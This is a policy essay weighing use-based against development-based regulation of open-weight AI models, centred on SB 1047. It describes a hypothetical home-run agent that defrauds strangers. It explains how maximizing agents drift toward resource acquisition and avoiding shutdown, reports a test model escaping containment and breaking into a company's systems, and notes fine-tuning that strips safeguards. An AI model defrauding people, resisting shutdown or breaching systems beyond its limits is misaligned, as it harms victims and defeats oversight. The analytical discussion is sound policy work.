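# Regulating use rather than development as the answer to open-weight AI risk

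## What are open-weight models, maximizing agents and use-based regulation?

Use-based regulation imposes legal duties and penalties based on what someone does with an AI system, regardless of who built the model inside it. Many of its supporters come from the open-source software world. They offer it as the answer to the worry that companies publish powerful AI models for anyone to download and nobody can supervise the copies. They argue that the law should let the models circulate and punish the people who do harm with them. They made this argument in 2024 against SB 1047, a California bill that would have put safety duties on developers of the largest models, and again in 2026 in the dispute over restricting open-weight models.

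Use-based regulation is easiest to picture when a known company runs a known product, and hardest to apply when a private person runs an autonomous program at home with an open-ended goal and leaves it unsupervised.

### Weights, and what it takes to run them

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT consists mostly of weights, also called parameters, which are a very long list of numbers. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024) gives the first few from Meta's Llama 3 70B as 0.0005, 0.0005, 0.0004 and 0.0012. To train a model, the developer starts with random weights, feeds in text, and repeatedly compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, adjusting the weights slightly each time to improve the prediction. Fine-tuning is the same procedure starting from trained weights, and it can cost a tiny fraction as much. Running the model requires the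 weights and a short program (under 300 lines for Llama 3) that mostly multiplies and adds lists of numbers.

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can copy, alter and run it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access. Howard, an AI researcher who helped devise the training method that current language models use, defines "release" as handing over a model's weights and code, and "deployment" as building and running a system that uses them. He argues from this distinction that law should govern only deployment.

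To run an open-weight model, a computer mainly needs enough fast memory to hold the weights. In August 2026 Meta published Muse Glimmer, a model with about 30 billion weights built for autonomous work on home computers. According to its download page, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta compressed each weight to roughly four bits. The 16.8-gigabyte file fits on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, and Meta puts the loss of accuracy at 1%. The model needs no cloud service or network connection. On a high-end gaming card, with a small helper model to speed it up, it produces about 233 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, or about 20 million a day if it runs continuously.

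Anyone can download the largest open-weight models, but hardly anyone can run them at home. The download page for Kimi-K3.1-Pro, the flagship model of the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. At four bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, more than forty times what a 32-gigabyte gaming card can hold. People who want to use a model this large rent machines from a cloud company or pay a firm that hosts it for them, which can be cheap. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, priced a long simulated cyberattack at developers' advertised rates. It cost about $85 on a closed model from Anthropic, $46 on the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. Renting does involve a third party with a customer account and a payment record, which is missing when someone runs a model on hardware they control.

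A developer cannot take back a model once it is published. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) lists what the developer of a closed model can do about misuse, which includes monitoring requests, banning users, repairing safeguards when someone finds a flaw, and withdrawing the model. All of these depend on controlling access, and publication permanently ends that control. Deleting the file from the download site does not disable the copies people already have. Hedlin (2026) argues for more American open-weight models in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, but he also describes them as lacking a "kill switch". A model trained to refuse harmful requests keeps that training after publication, though users can often remove it.

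### How capable are open-weight models now?

Open-weight models trail the best closed models by about three to seven months, depending on the measure. AISI estimated the gap in cyber skills at four to seven months. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models from February 2026 on 70 short tasks, which ranged from beginner level to work that requires a decade of experience. On a simulated corporate network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model from November 2025. The gap was narrower than the six to ten months AISI had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

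AISI treats the network result as the weaker evidence because it used fewer networks than short tasks. The simulated networks also lack the active defenders that a well-protected real network would have. AISI thinks it slightly underrated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. It also warned that the figure does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump in cyber skill that two closed models made in April 2026. CAISI, AISI's US government counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but still well short of the strongest closed American models.

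Barry's later analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), placed the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. It used a different test from AISI's, so it is poor evidence that the gap has widened again. The gap is shorter on general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on December 3 that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and that Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

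The 93-day gap does not measure cyber capability, because Moonshot cut hacking data before it published the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Raschka's comparison also leaves out models that laboratories have built but not released, so the true gap to the frontier is probably larger.

Open-weight models half a year behind the frontier are still quite capable. The October 2026 findings in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* include an experiment with the browser Firefox, whose makers publish security fixes before users receive them. Working from those fixes, GLM-5.3 produced one-click attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

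None of these numbers applies to a home computer, which cannot hold the leading models. The nearest estimate is an old one from August 2025, when Epoch AI found that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier of six to twelve months earlier. It added that the real lag may be longer, since developers of small models are more likely to tune them to the tests. Muse Glimmer gives a more current idea of what such models can do. Meta reports that it solves 76% of the problems in a standard set of real software repairs and completes about 66% of a set of tasks on an ordinary desktop computer. Failing a third of the time is a serious defect in an office assistant, but it matters much less in a program that sends ten thousand messages and needs a handful of replies.

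### From model to agent

A model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent is a model that ordinary software runs in a loop with tools. The program sends the model a goal and a list of available tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. The model outputs a request to use one of them. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the text so far and sends it all back to the model, which produces its next request. The steps in between need no human approval unless the operator, the person or firm that starts the agent and gives it its goal, requires it.

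Free programs such as OpenClaw and Hermes Agent supply the loop. The download page for Muse Glimmer gives the commands for connecting the model to either program, and the OpenClaw set-up includes an option named "accept-risk". Meta trained the model for this sort of work. When a tool fails, the model is supposed to diagnose the error and try again instead of stopping.

The agent's next action depends heavily on how the operator words the goal. If $x$ is the money earned, the agent's score is $\min(x, 500)$ when the goal is "earn $500, then stop" and $x$ when the goal is "earn as much as you can". Suppose the agent has made $480 and finds a scheme with an even chance of gaining $2,000 or losing $400. Under the open-ended goal, the scheme is worth $0.5 \times 2000 - 0.5 \times 400 = 800$ dollars on average, so the agent should take it. Under the capped goal, a win adds only $20 to the score,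 so the average is $0.5 \times 20 - 0.5 \times 400 = -190$ and the agent should decline it.

An agent with the uncapped goal is a maximizing agent, which means it never reaches a point where it has done enough. A limited-ambition agent has a stopping point, or a cap on effort, resources or side effects. The words "then stop" matter as much as the figure, because an agent told only to have $500 could keep working indefinitely to become more certain that it has the money. A cap limits how much an agent can cheat and for how long, but it doesn't make the agent honest, because the agent could still get the $500 by cheating someone.

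Open-ended goals also tend to favour behaviour that nobody specified. Almost any plan for earning more works better with more money to invest, more computing power, more accounts and more copies of the agent, so acquiring these is a sensible step whatever the business is. An agent also earns nothing while it is switched off, so a plan that avoids being switched off produces more total income than one that doesn't. The agent needs only a goal for which more is always better and enough planning skill to notice what helps, not malice or a fear of death. Philosophers call this pattern instrumental convergence. It is a tendency rather than a law. Present-day agents are language models following an instruction, not perfect calculators of expected income, and one of them may well declare success after a good week and quit, even though nothing in the instruction tells it to.

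### Where law can attach

A legislator who wants to prevent harm from such an agent can step in when a developer trains the model, when the developer publishes the weights, or when somebody uses the model. Rules on training are development-based, rules on publishing weights are release-based, and rules on what people do with a model are use-based. SB 1047 included a development-based rule that would have required developers, before they began training a large model, to build in a way to shut it down fully.

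Rules also differ in timing. Before-the-fact rules, such as licences and compulsory tests, apply before any harm occurs. After-the-fact rules impose penalties and damages once harm has occurred. Either kind can apply at any of the three places.

| Rule attaches to | Before the fact | After the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Compulsory testing or a written safety plan | Damages from a developer whose careless training led to harm |
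| Release | Official approval before weights go online | Penalties for a publisher whose weights made a disaster possible |
| Use | A duty to supervise an agent or cap its spending | Prosecution for fraud; a victim's claim for damages |

Use-based regulation includes more than punishing harmful uses, which is only the bottom-right cell of this table, though people on both sides of the debate often treat it as the whole approach. A speed limit, for example, is a rule about using a car, and the police can enforce it before anyone gets hurt. Where a rule applies matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a rule on release has to work the first time, on the day of publication. Legislators can revise a rule on use as often as they like, but it has no effect unless someone can find the user.

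### An agent told to maximize income

Suppose an anonymous person downloads an open-weight model small enough to run on a home gaming computer. The person connects it to a free agent program, gives it a browser, an email account and a way to receive payments, and types one instruction, "make as much money as you can." The person then leaves it alone, and money arrives. Some weeks later, people in several places find that, after long and convincing correspondence, they have paid fictitious sellers for things that don't exist.

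The operator told the agent to make money, with no limit on the amount and no end date, and gave it the tools to do so. The operator did not order fraud, choose the victims, or write or read any of the messages sent to them. The operator also did not forbid fraud, ask the agent to check before taking anyone's money, or monitor it. No AI company saw the requests, because the model ran on the operator's own machine. The operator may not know about the fraud when the first victim calls a bank.

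## Why do open-source advocates want law to govern use and not development?

The argument for regulating use slightly predates ChatGPT. In 2022 the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, proposed extending the draft AI Act to general-purpose models, including ones that developers give away. In Brookings' *The EU’s attempt to regulate open-source AI is counterproductive*, Alex Engler (2022) objected that the European Commission's original draft was already sufficient because it covered risky applications such as hiring software. Under that draft, a company that sorted job applicants with a free model would have to comply, but the people who published the model would not. Engler expected that imposing duties on the models themselves would discourage open-source developers without making anyone's use of the models safer.

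A year later, Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, quoted Engler and gave the position a slogan, "Regulate usage, not development". In his *Written Statement* to a US Senate forum, the AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng argued for regulating applications, such as medical devices, biological products and weapons, but not the technology used in them, such as motors. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, made the case to Congress and the state legislatures on behalf of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z).

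By the summer of 2026, attention had shifted to Chinese open-weight models. The think tank CEPA listed a reported White House proposal to ban them outright among the positions under debate. In July, JP Schnapper-Casteras opposed bans of that kind in a piece for the Atlantic Council, under the heading "Regulate conduct, not code". In August, Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the administration's AI framework left out open models.

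Several of these writers have money at stake. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI firms, as does the venture firm where Schnapper-Casteras is a partner, and Howard runs an AI laboratory. Some of their opponents have interests too. Howard pointed out that many people behind one licensing proposal had ties to OpenAI and Google, which would find it easier than a newcomer to get a licence.

No single writer sets the argument out in full, but together they rely on five premises:

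1. A model does nothing until someone uses it.
2. Nobody can certify that a general-purpose tool is safe.
3. The wrongdoer is responsible for a misuse, and the toolmaker is not.
4. Existing law already forbids the harms.
5. Rules on models concentrate power in a few firms.

If all five are true, rules on models are useless and costly, and rules on use are sufficient.

### 1. A model does nothing until someone uses it

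Howard concluded in 2023 that "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity", because a model on its own only does arithmetic. His June 2024 article on SB 1047 dealt with the awkward case of a developer who connects a half-trained model to outside systems to see how it performs. Howard counted that as deployment, and he wanted the law to treat deployment inside a company the same as deployment to customers.

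An incident in 2026 showed why Howard needed that clause. According to preliminary accounts relayed by Schnapper-Casteras, an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. OpenAI had not released the model, but it had deployed it by Howard's definition, so a rule on deployment would have applied. Existing AI rules may be narrower. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* concluded that the EU's duty to report serious AI incidents would probably not cover this one, because the only category that might fit, harm to property, seems to refer to physical objects.

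Howard is right that a model is harmless until someone uses it, but that doesn't show that the law should regulate only use. Dynamite in a locked shed is harmless too, and nobody concludes that anyone should be free to make it. Howard's conclusion follows only if users can deal with whatever went wrong during development.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) think users often can't detect a model's tendency to deceive people, which it probably acquired in training. Users may also be the victims, and a rule on use makes little sense as protection for someone whose own AI system is blackmailing or defrauding them. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that researchers disagree about whether experiments showing deceptive models predict behaviour outside the laboratory. Even so, they seem right that developers are better able to check. Someone who types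 "make as much money as you can" into an agent program at home has no idea how readily the model will lie for money, while the developer could at least run tests to find out.

Turning a list of numbers into a working system also takes less work than it did when Howard wrote. Muse Glimmer was built for agent work, so it is more like a nearly finished appliance than one of Ng's motors.

Lawyers also have no settled way to say where the model ends and the system begins. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) traces most legal and technical definitions of the two to a few sources, chiefly a standard AI textbook. Howard (2024), in *The definition of ‘Artificial Intelligence’ in SB 1047*, found that the bill defined an AI "model" in words originally written for AI "systems".

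### 2. Nobody can certify a general-purpose tool as safe

Howard argues that a developer cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse a model, just as a pen manufacturer cannot guarantee that no customer will write a blackmail note. On this argument, the only way to be certain is to withhold the model from everyone and offer the public a restricted service instead.

Howard's 2024 article illustrates the problem with Qwen 2 72B, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Alibaba had tuned to give the Chinese government's position on Taiwan and on the detention camps in Xinjiang. Another developer fine-tuned the model, using about 0.03% of the original training time, and the new version gave roughly the opposite answers. A regulator who had tested the original would have learned little about the new version. Howard noted that under an amendment the sponsor of SB 1047 had announced, the original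 developer would have stayed responsible for altered versions until the fine-tuning reached 25% of the original computation.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that even a model nobody could alter would lack the context to identify some harmful requests. A phishing email is an ordinary email with a link in it. The malicious part is the linked web page, which the model has no access to, so a developer could reliably stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. Ng (2024) observed in *Regulate AI Applications, Not Technology* that fake product reviews raise the same difficulty, because a spammer's request looks just like a real customer's. Agents make it even harder to certify a model as safe. A commentary in Fortune (2026) pointed out that a certifier would have to anticipate every tool an agent might use,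 including tools that don't exist yet.

These arguments count against requiring developers to guarantee safety, but safety law usually demands less than that. Cars have to pass crash tests, for example, though the tests don't prevent every death. SB 1047 in its final form would have required developers to take reasonable care. Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some precautions belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make an exception for sexual images of children, which a model can sensibly refuse to produce because they are harmful in any context.

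Their argument is also mainly about people who intend to misuse a model. They think it applies to accidents too, but less strongly, as in the case of the home agent that committed fraud. The phisher gets help by hiding the context from the model, but nobody hides anything from the home agent, which invented the goods, wrote the messages and took the payments itself. The text it is processing contains everything needed to recognise the fraud. Whether it goes ahead anyway depends a good deal on how its developer trained it, and this operator, unlike a determined criminal, has no particular reason to remove that training. Model-level safety is therefore more useful against a careless operator than against a malicious one.

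Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that closed models have an advantage. A company that sees users' requests can review hundreds of them from one account and spot a pattern, which is much easier than judging each request as it arrives. The risk of suspension or prosecution may also deter some users. In March 2024, they judged that open models added little risk in one part of cybersecurity, the automated discovery of vulnerabilities. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox have since made that judgement out of date.

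### 3. The wrongdoer is responsible, and the toolmaker is not

Perault writes that if someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker, and legislators don't respond by regulating how hammers are made. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, Ng (2024) argues that if motor manufacturers were liable for every harmful use of a motor, they would shut down or make motors too weak to be useful, and society would lose blenders and dialysis machines as well as guided bombs. An essay from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) imagines a carmaker that is liable when a suicide bomber drives one of its cars into a market. The carmaker would release a car only under a contract that gave it control over every later use.

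Engler noted that the EU Council's draft AI Act exempted developers who banned misuse of their models and prevented it. He said open-source developers could not meet the second condition after releasing a model. He also worried that a company whose product caused a disaster would sue the volunteers who had built the open-source model it used.

Howard himself allows an exception to the rule about toolmakers, though. He writes that they don't generally get into trouble unless they were negligent or clearly and directly contributed to the harm. So the disagreement is about what counts as negligence in publishing a model. A hammer manufacturer can do almost nothing about assault, but Moonshot could do something about hacking, and did when it cut hacking data before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro. Lawyers sometimes apply the "least cost avoider" principle, which places a duty on whoever can prevent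 the harm at the lowest cost, and Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to it in this debate. For most frauds that is the fraudster, but where the operator doesn't know a fraud is happening, it may well be someone else.

Narayanan and Kapoor also say that developers who profit from good uses of AI have a moral responsibility to bear some of the social costs of bad uses. They add that the law currently has no way to make developers do so.

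The comparison with hammers also fails because an AI agent picks its own steps. Its operator may not have chosen the step that caused harm, whereas a person holding a hammer chooses what it does. The law of fraud and negligence determines whether the operator is legally responsible anyway.

### 4. Existing law already forbids the harms

Fraud statutes contain no exception for fraud by computer, and Perault makes the same point about civil rights, antitrust and consumer protection laws. He wants governments to fund enforcement of these laws before writing new ones, for example by training prosecutors to build cases that involve AI.

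Dean Ball's newsletter piece *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* (2024) distinguishes regulating conduct from regulating uses, a difference the slogans tend to blur. Regulating conduct means, for example, banning fraud however anyone commits it, while regulating uses means writing separate rules for AI in classrooms, insurance companies, police departments and other settings. Ball favours the first and thinks the EU chose the second. The EU's AI Act restricts systems that infer people's emotions at work or at school. Because GPT-4o could guess a person's mood through a phone camera, it was unclear whether a European teacher could lawfully use it in class, even though teachers may judge a student's mood from their face without AI.

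Ball was answering Samuel Hammond and Zvi Mowshowitz, who objected that rules on use reach much further than rules on a few laboratories. Mowshowitz predicted that a state that tries to check everyone's use of everything will end up with universal surveillance. HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, lends the objection some support. Under it, Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude, an employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Rules on use are also harder to write for general-purpose models. Jeremie Harris told a Canadian parliamentary committee that nobody can count all the uses of a system like ChatGPT, and that regulating them one by one is a losing game of whac-a-mole (openparliament.ca).

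Laws against conduct avoid both difficulties, because a fraud statute doesn't have to list technologies and places no burden on honest people. But these laws mostly take effect after someone has committed the offence.

The claim that existing law already covers harmful uses of AI is too strong. Andrew Ng's two favourite examples of good AI law, in *Regulate AI Applications, Not Technology*, are a Federal Trade Commission ban on fake reviews and the DEFIANCE Act, a bill to penalise people who make or distribute sexual deepfakes without consent. Both were new in 2024, and lawmakers would hardly have needed them if the existing rules had been adequate. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has also shifted its position. Its paper *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* still puts punishing harmful uses first, but it asks the Justice Department to look for gaps in the law and suggests that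 a federal office test models for dangerous capabilities, including help with biological attacks and the ability to evade human control. The firm presents these tests as a way to gather evidence and doesn't propose requiring permission to publish a model.

### 5. Rules on models concentrate power in a few firms

Howard gives the most space to the argument that restricting access to AI models would bind the public but not the rich or the unscrupulous. If regulators let the public use only a restricted service, the company's own staff would still have the full, more capable model, and would become very powerful if AI does. Others who want power would then have a reason to steal the weights, bribe somebody for them or train a rival model. Howard put the cost of training a leading model at about $100 million in 2023, which any large company or government could afford. People seeking power would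 also have a reason to try to capture the licensing board.

A less dramatic version of the argument is about legal costs. In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, Howard predicted that only big businesses with well-funded legal teams would make general-purpose tools if the makers were liable for misuse. By 2026 many smaller firms depended on open models. Schnapper-Casteras cites a survey by the start-up investor Y Combinator in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. When Hugging Face suffered a break-in, it used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate after closed services had blocked the work.

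Ng told the Senate that large companies exaggerate the dangers of AI in order to "pull up the ladder" behind them. His claim was easier to believe in 2023. In the summer of 2026, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI all signed a public letter in which, by CEPA's account, they denied that closed models are inherently safer and warned that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The signatories may be right, but these five are themselves powerful incumbents.

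How much a rule concentrates power depends on what it requires. Requiring developers to guarantee safety would end open publication, because anyone can fine-tune a published model and no developer can guarantee that the modified version is safe. Developers could still publish openly if they only had to run tests and report the results. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest applying rules only to developers that spend more than, say, $1 billion a year on advanced AI research, which would exempt start-ups. Rules on use can also favour large firms, because a bank has a department that can write impact assessments and a corner shop does not.

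Howard also warned that rules on development might be impossible to undo. Release is harder to undo, since legislatures do repeal laws but, as Just Security noted, no ban can recall downloaded weights. Howard's advice not to hurry relied on a forecast that put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1%. Progress since then has made that look far too low.

### Rules on use before any harm

Howard wanted the regulation of use to include precautions before anyone is harmed, whereas Perault's hammer analogy suggests only prosecution afterward. In 2023, Howard proposed that anyone connecting an AI system to sensitive infrastructure should have to disclose it, and that the riskier connections should require safety checks and an audit in advance. If a benchtop DNA printer could make a dangerous pathogen, Howard would secure the printers, which is a large job but a much smaller one than restricting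 the world's computers.

In 2024 he went further and suggested a redraft of SB 1047. The bill would apply to "covered systems" instead of "covered models" and would count the computing power behind every model in the system. People who deployed such a system could test how it behaves in practice, put a human in charge of its decisions, give those affected a way to appeal, and monitor its inputs and outputs automatically. Such rules would apply before harm occurs and could prevent a good deal of it.

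Rules on use suit a hospital or a bank well. In a paper for the Hoover Institution, Steven Koonin, who doubts that governments can control AI development worldwide, calls rules on domestic use feasible and already under way. His examples are hiring, lending, medical diagnosis, policing and self-driving cars. In nearly all of these, an inspector would know which organization to check.

The home agent probably falls outside the redraft altogether. SB 1047 applied to models that took more than $10^{26}$ calculations to train. A common rule of thumb puts training at six calculations per weight for each token of text, so a model with 30 billion weights would need

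$$\frac{10^{26}}{6 \times 30 \times 10^{9}} \approx 5.6 \times 10^{14}$$

tokens to reach the threshold. That is about 560 trillion, dozens of times what Meta used for Llama 3. Ng's proposal misses the home agent for a different reason. He would put the strictest duties on applications with the most users, so that a service with 100 million users faces more scrutiny than a project with 100. An agent that writes to ten thousand strangers on behalf of one person has a single user.

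If a legislature dropped both thresholds and required every operator to supervise every agent, someone running an agent on a home computer would have to test the system, monitor it and report any trouble themselves, and no one else would be there to notice if they didn't. Narayanan and Kapoor would make whoever hosts a model watch for misuse, which works when the host is a company and the user is its customer, but on a home computer the host and the user are the same person.

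After recommending safeguards for deployed systems, Howard admits that another developer could always remove them from open-source software, and that regulation of this kind "can't actually control what people do". It can only define what is legal. The law against burglary has the same limit, but it is still useful because burglars expect that the police might catch them. If operators of home agents don't expect that they might be caught, Howard's safeguards are close to voluntary for them.

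### Hammers, encryption, explosives and pathogens

Advocates of use-based law cite many technologies that frightened people and turned out well. Howard lists the printing press, for which Pope Alexander VI demanded church permission in 1501, along with computers, the internet and encryption. His encryption example includes the Clipper Chip of the 1990s, a device through which the US government hoped to keep access to private communications. Perault adds the protocols that carry web pages and email. Legislators left all of these technologies largely unrestricted and targeted particular abuses.

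For some other technologies, the law regulates more than use. In the United States, people need a federal licence to make or sell explosives, and a licence or permit to buy them. Laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens must register with the government, and the FBI vets the staff who handle them. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 bans the distribution of tools whose main purpose is to break copy protection. Howard cites the Act as an example of targeted law for the internet, but this ban covers tools, many of them software, and applies before anyone has copied a film.

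Three differences might explain why a technology ends up in one group or the other. The entries below are rough judgements.

| Technology | Worst harm by one user | Catching the user | Lawful share of use | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammers | A few victims | Fairly easy | Nearly all | On misuse |
| Computers and internet protocols | Large thefts, disrupted services | Often hard | Nearly all | On misuse |
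| Encryption | Conceals other crimes | Hard | Nearly all | On misuse, after export controls loosened |
| Explosives | Hundreds of deaths | Moderate | Nearly all | On making, selling and buying |
| Dangerous pathogens | Possibly millions of deaths | Hard | Nearly all | On possession |
| Copy-protection breakers | Lost sales | Hard | Small, in Congress's view | On making and distribution |
| Open-weight agents, run at home | Fraud and hacking at scale, and rising | Probably hard | Nearly all | Disputed |

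Advocates prefer to judge a tool by the share of its use that is lawful, and open-weight agents do well on that test. Tech Policy Press reports an estimate that Chinese open models alone account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. But mining companies need a licence for explosives even though they use them lawfully every day. Suppose each ordinary use of a tool is worth $10 and one use in a million does serious harm. If the average serious misuse costs more than about $10 million, the tool does more harm than good, even though almost all of its uses are harmless.

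Governments restrict who can make or hold explosives and pathogens because the harm they can do is so severe. Ng argued that AI is nowhere near that class. He multiplied a 0.1% chance that a leading system goes rogue by a 1% chance that other systems fail to stop it and a 1% chance that it finds a way to kill everyone, which gives one in ten million over a century. He offered the figures only as an illustration, but multiplying them this way treats the risks as independent, and whatever made one leading system go rogue might well affect the others. A bigger problem is that he used extinction as the threshold, when governments license dynamite because it can kill a few dozen people.

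Difficulty in catching users doesn't by itself determine whether the law should govern a technology's development or only its use, as encryption shows. But it makes the severity of the possible harm matter more, because punishment is a poor substitute for prevention when few offenders are punished. The comparison to a hammer is most misleading here, because an attacker with a hammer has to be in the room with the victim, while the operator of an AI agent can be on another continent and doesn't have to be awake when the agent acts.

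The table doesn't show whether an early control would hold. Explosives and pathogens are physical and have a limited number of suppliers. Encryption is information, which people can copy at no cost, and that is one reason the attempt to contain it failed. Tools for breaking copy protection remain easy to find online more than 25 years after Congress banned them. Koonin argues in a paper for the Hoover Institution that AI is unlike the dual-use technologies governments have controlled before because it is hard to verify who is developing what. Open weights are in one respect harder to contain than ordinary open-source software, because thousands of versions with the safeguards removed already circulate, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*.

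Encryption is therefore the closest comparison. With both, lawful users vastly outnumber criminals, the criminals are hard to identify, and the files are hard to contain. But the two differ in how severe the harm can be. Encryption hides what people do but does nothing on its own, and a stronger cipher doesn't make its user a more capable criminal in the way a stronger agent does. An agent that defrauds strangers for a few weeks does about as much damage as a small gang of human fraudsters, and nobody licenses computers because of such gangs. Before arguing for openness, the Abundance Institute's *Regulating Machine Learning Open-Source Software* quotes a limit proposed by Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI. He hoped humanity would decide not to open-source language models "that can reliably survive and spread on their own". Once a model can do that, finding and punishing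 its operator no longer stops it.

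## What happened to the argument in California and in the laws and bills that followed?

California's legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, had amended it repeatedly, partly to answer open-source critics, so the version that reached Newsom was milder than the one Howard attacked in June. Since then, three states have passed lighter laws governing developers of the largest models, Congress has debated several bills without passing one, and the White House has considered restricting Chinese open-weight models and backed off. Open-source advocates have mostly got their way on publishing weights, but they have had much less success persuading legislators to regulate use instead of development.

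### What SB 1047 required in the end

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", which took more than $10^{26}$ calculations and more than $100 million to train. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model became the developer of a new one only if the fine-tuning used at least $3 \times 10^{25}$ calculations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds but not lowered the dollar amounts, so it could not have extended the bill to hobbyists or most start-ups.

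The developer's duties concerned "critical harm", which the bill defined as any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human supervision, if its conduct would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence in a person
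- other harms of comparable severity

The home agent that defrauded strangers fits the third item except for the amount. If it took $50,000, that would be one ten-thousandth of the threshold. The bill doesn't specify whether losses from many separate copies of one model add up. The agent's model is also far too small to be a covered model, so the bill wouldn't have applied even if the losses had been large enough.

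Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, write a safety plan and build in a way to shut it down. Before releasing the model, or using it in-house for anything except training, testing and legal compliance, the developer had to test whether it could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it beyond those three purposes. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

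The shutdown duty applied to the model, its copies and its altered versions only where the developer controlled them. This limit made open publication compatible with the bill, but the duty therefore covered only copies the developer could already switch off. It did not extend to downloaded copies, which nobody can switch off.

Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could sue a developer for breaking one of the bill's duties, but developers were not liable for every misuse of their models. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider the quality of its safety plan, whether it had followed the plan, and how the plan compared with those of similar developers. If the violation caused death, injury or loss of property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could be up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30%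 for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. The court could also award damages. Victims kept their existing rights to sue but gained no new ones.

A few provisions came closer to regulating the people who use models. Operators of very large computing clusters had to record the identity, payment details and internet addresses of customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut those customers off. Developers had to take reasonable care to make a model's harmful actions traceable to it. Neither rule would help much with an agent on a home computer, because a gaming card is tens of thousands of times too slow to count as a cluster, and knowing which model wrote a fraudulent email doesn't reveal who was running it.

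### Which objections the amendments met

Early drafts of the bill came close to requiring the guarantee of safety that Howard and Ng called impossible. To be exempt from the heavier duties, a developer had to show that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. A later draft softened this to "reasonable assurance". An Assembly committee then proposed removing the exemption, and the final text required reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence law.

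The final text also addressed the fear that the bill would crush small developers. It set thresholds of $100 million for training and $10 million for fine-tuning, and few small developers spend that much. Anyone who reached the fine-tuning threshold would have taken on the duties of a developer. The board that would have approved changes to the thresholds had a seat for a member of the open-source community.

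Howard's main request was that the legislature regulate deployed systems, but the bill still regulated models. The original developer also kept some responsibility for what others did to published copies, because it had to consider in its testing whether people could alter the model in dangerous ways, such as by removing safeguards.

The bill's final text contains what looks like a drafting error. It counts a lightly fine-tuned copy as a "derivative" of the original only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this leaves out the cheap fine-tuning that people use to remove safeguards, although another clause might cover such a copy once somebody combines it with other software. A court would probably have had to decide which copies the bill covered.

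Wiener answered Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator in an open letter in July 2024. He denied that the bill would end open source, saying that the duty to shut down a model covered only copies the developer controlled and that anyone who fine-tuned a model enough became responsible for it. He said start-ups fell below the $100 million threshold. He also pointed out that people harmed by a model could already sue its developer under existing law, and that the bill's liability rule was narrower.

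Wiener was right about what the bill said, but his replies don't fully answer the objection about release. A company that sells access could have argued that its monitoring and bans made the remaining risk reasonable, while a developer that publishes weights could not. SB 1047 could therefore have allowed a company to sell access to a sufficiently capable model but not to publish its weights. That result is defensible if the danger is real, but it is also the concentration of power that Howard warned about.

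### Newsom's two complaints

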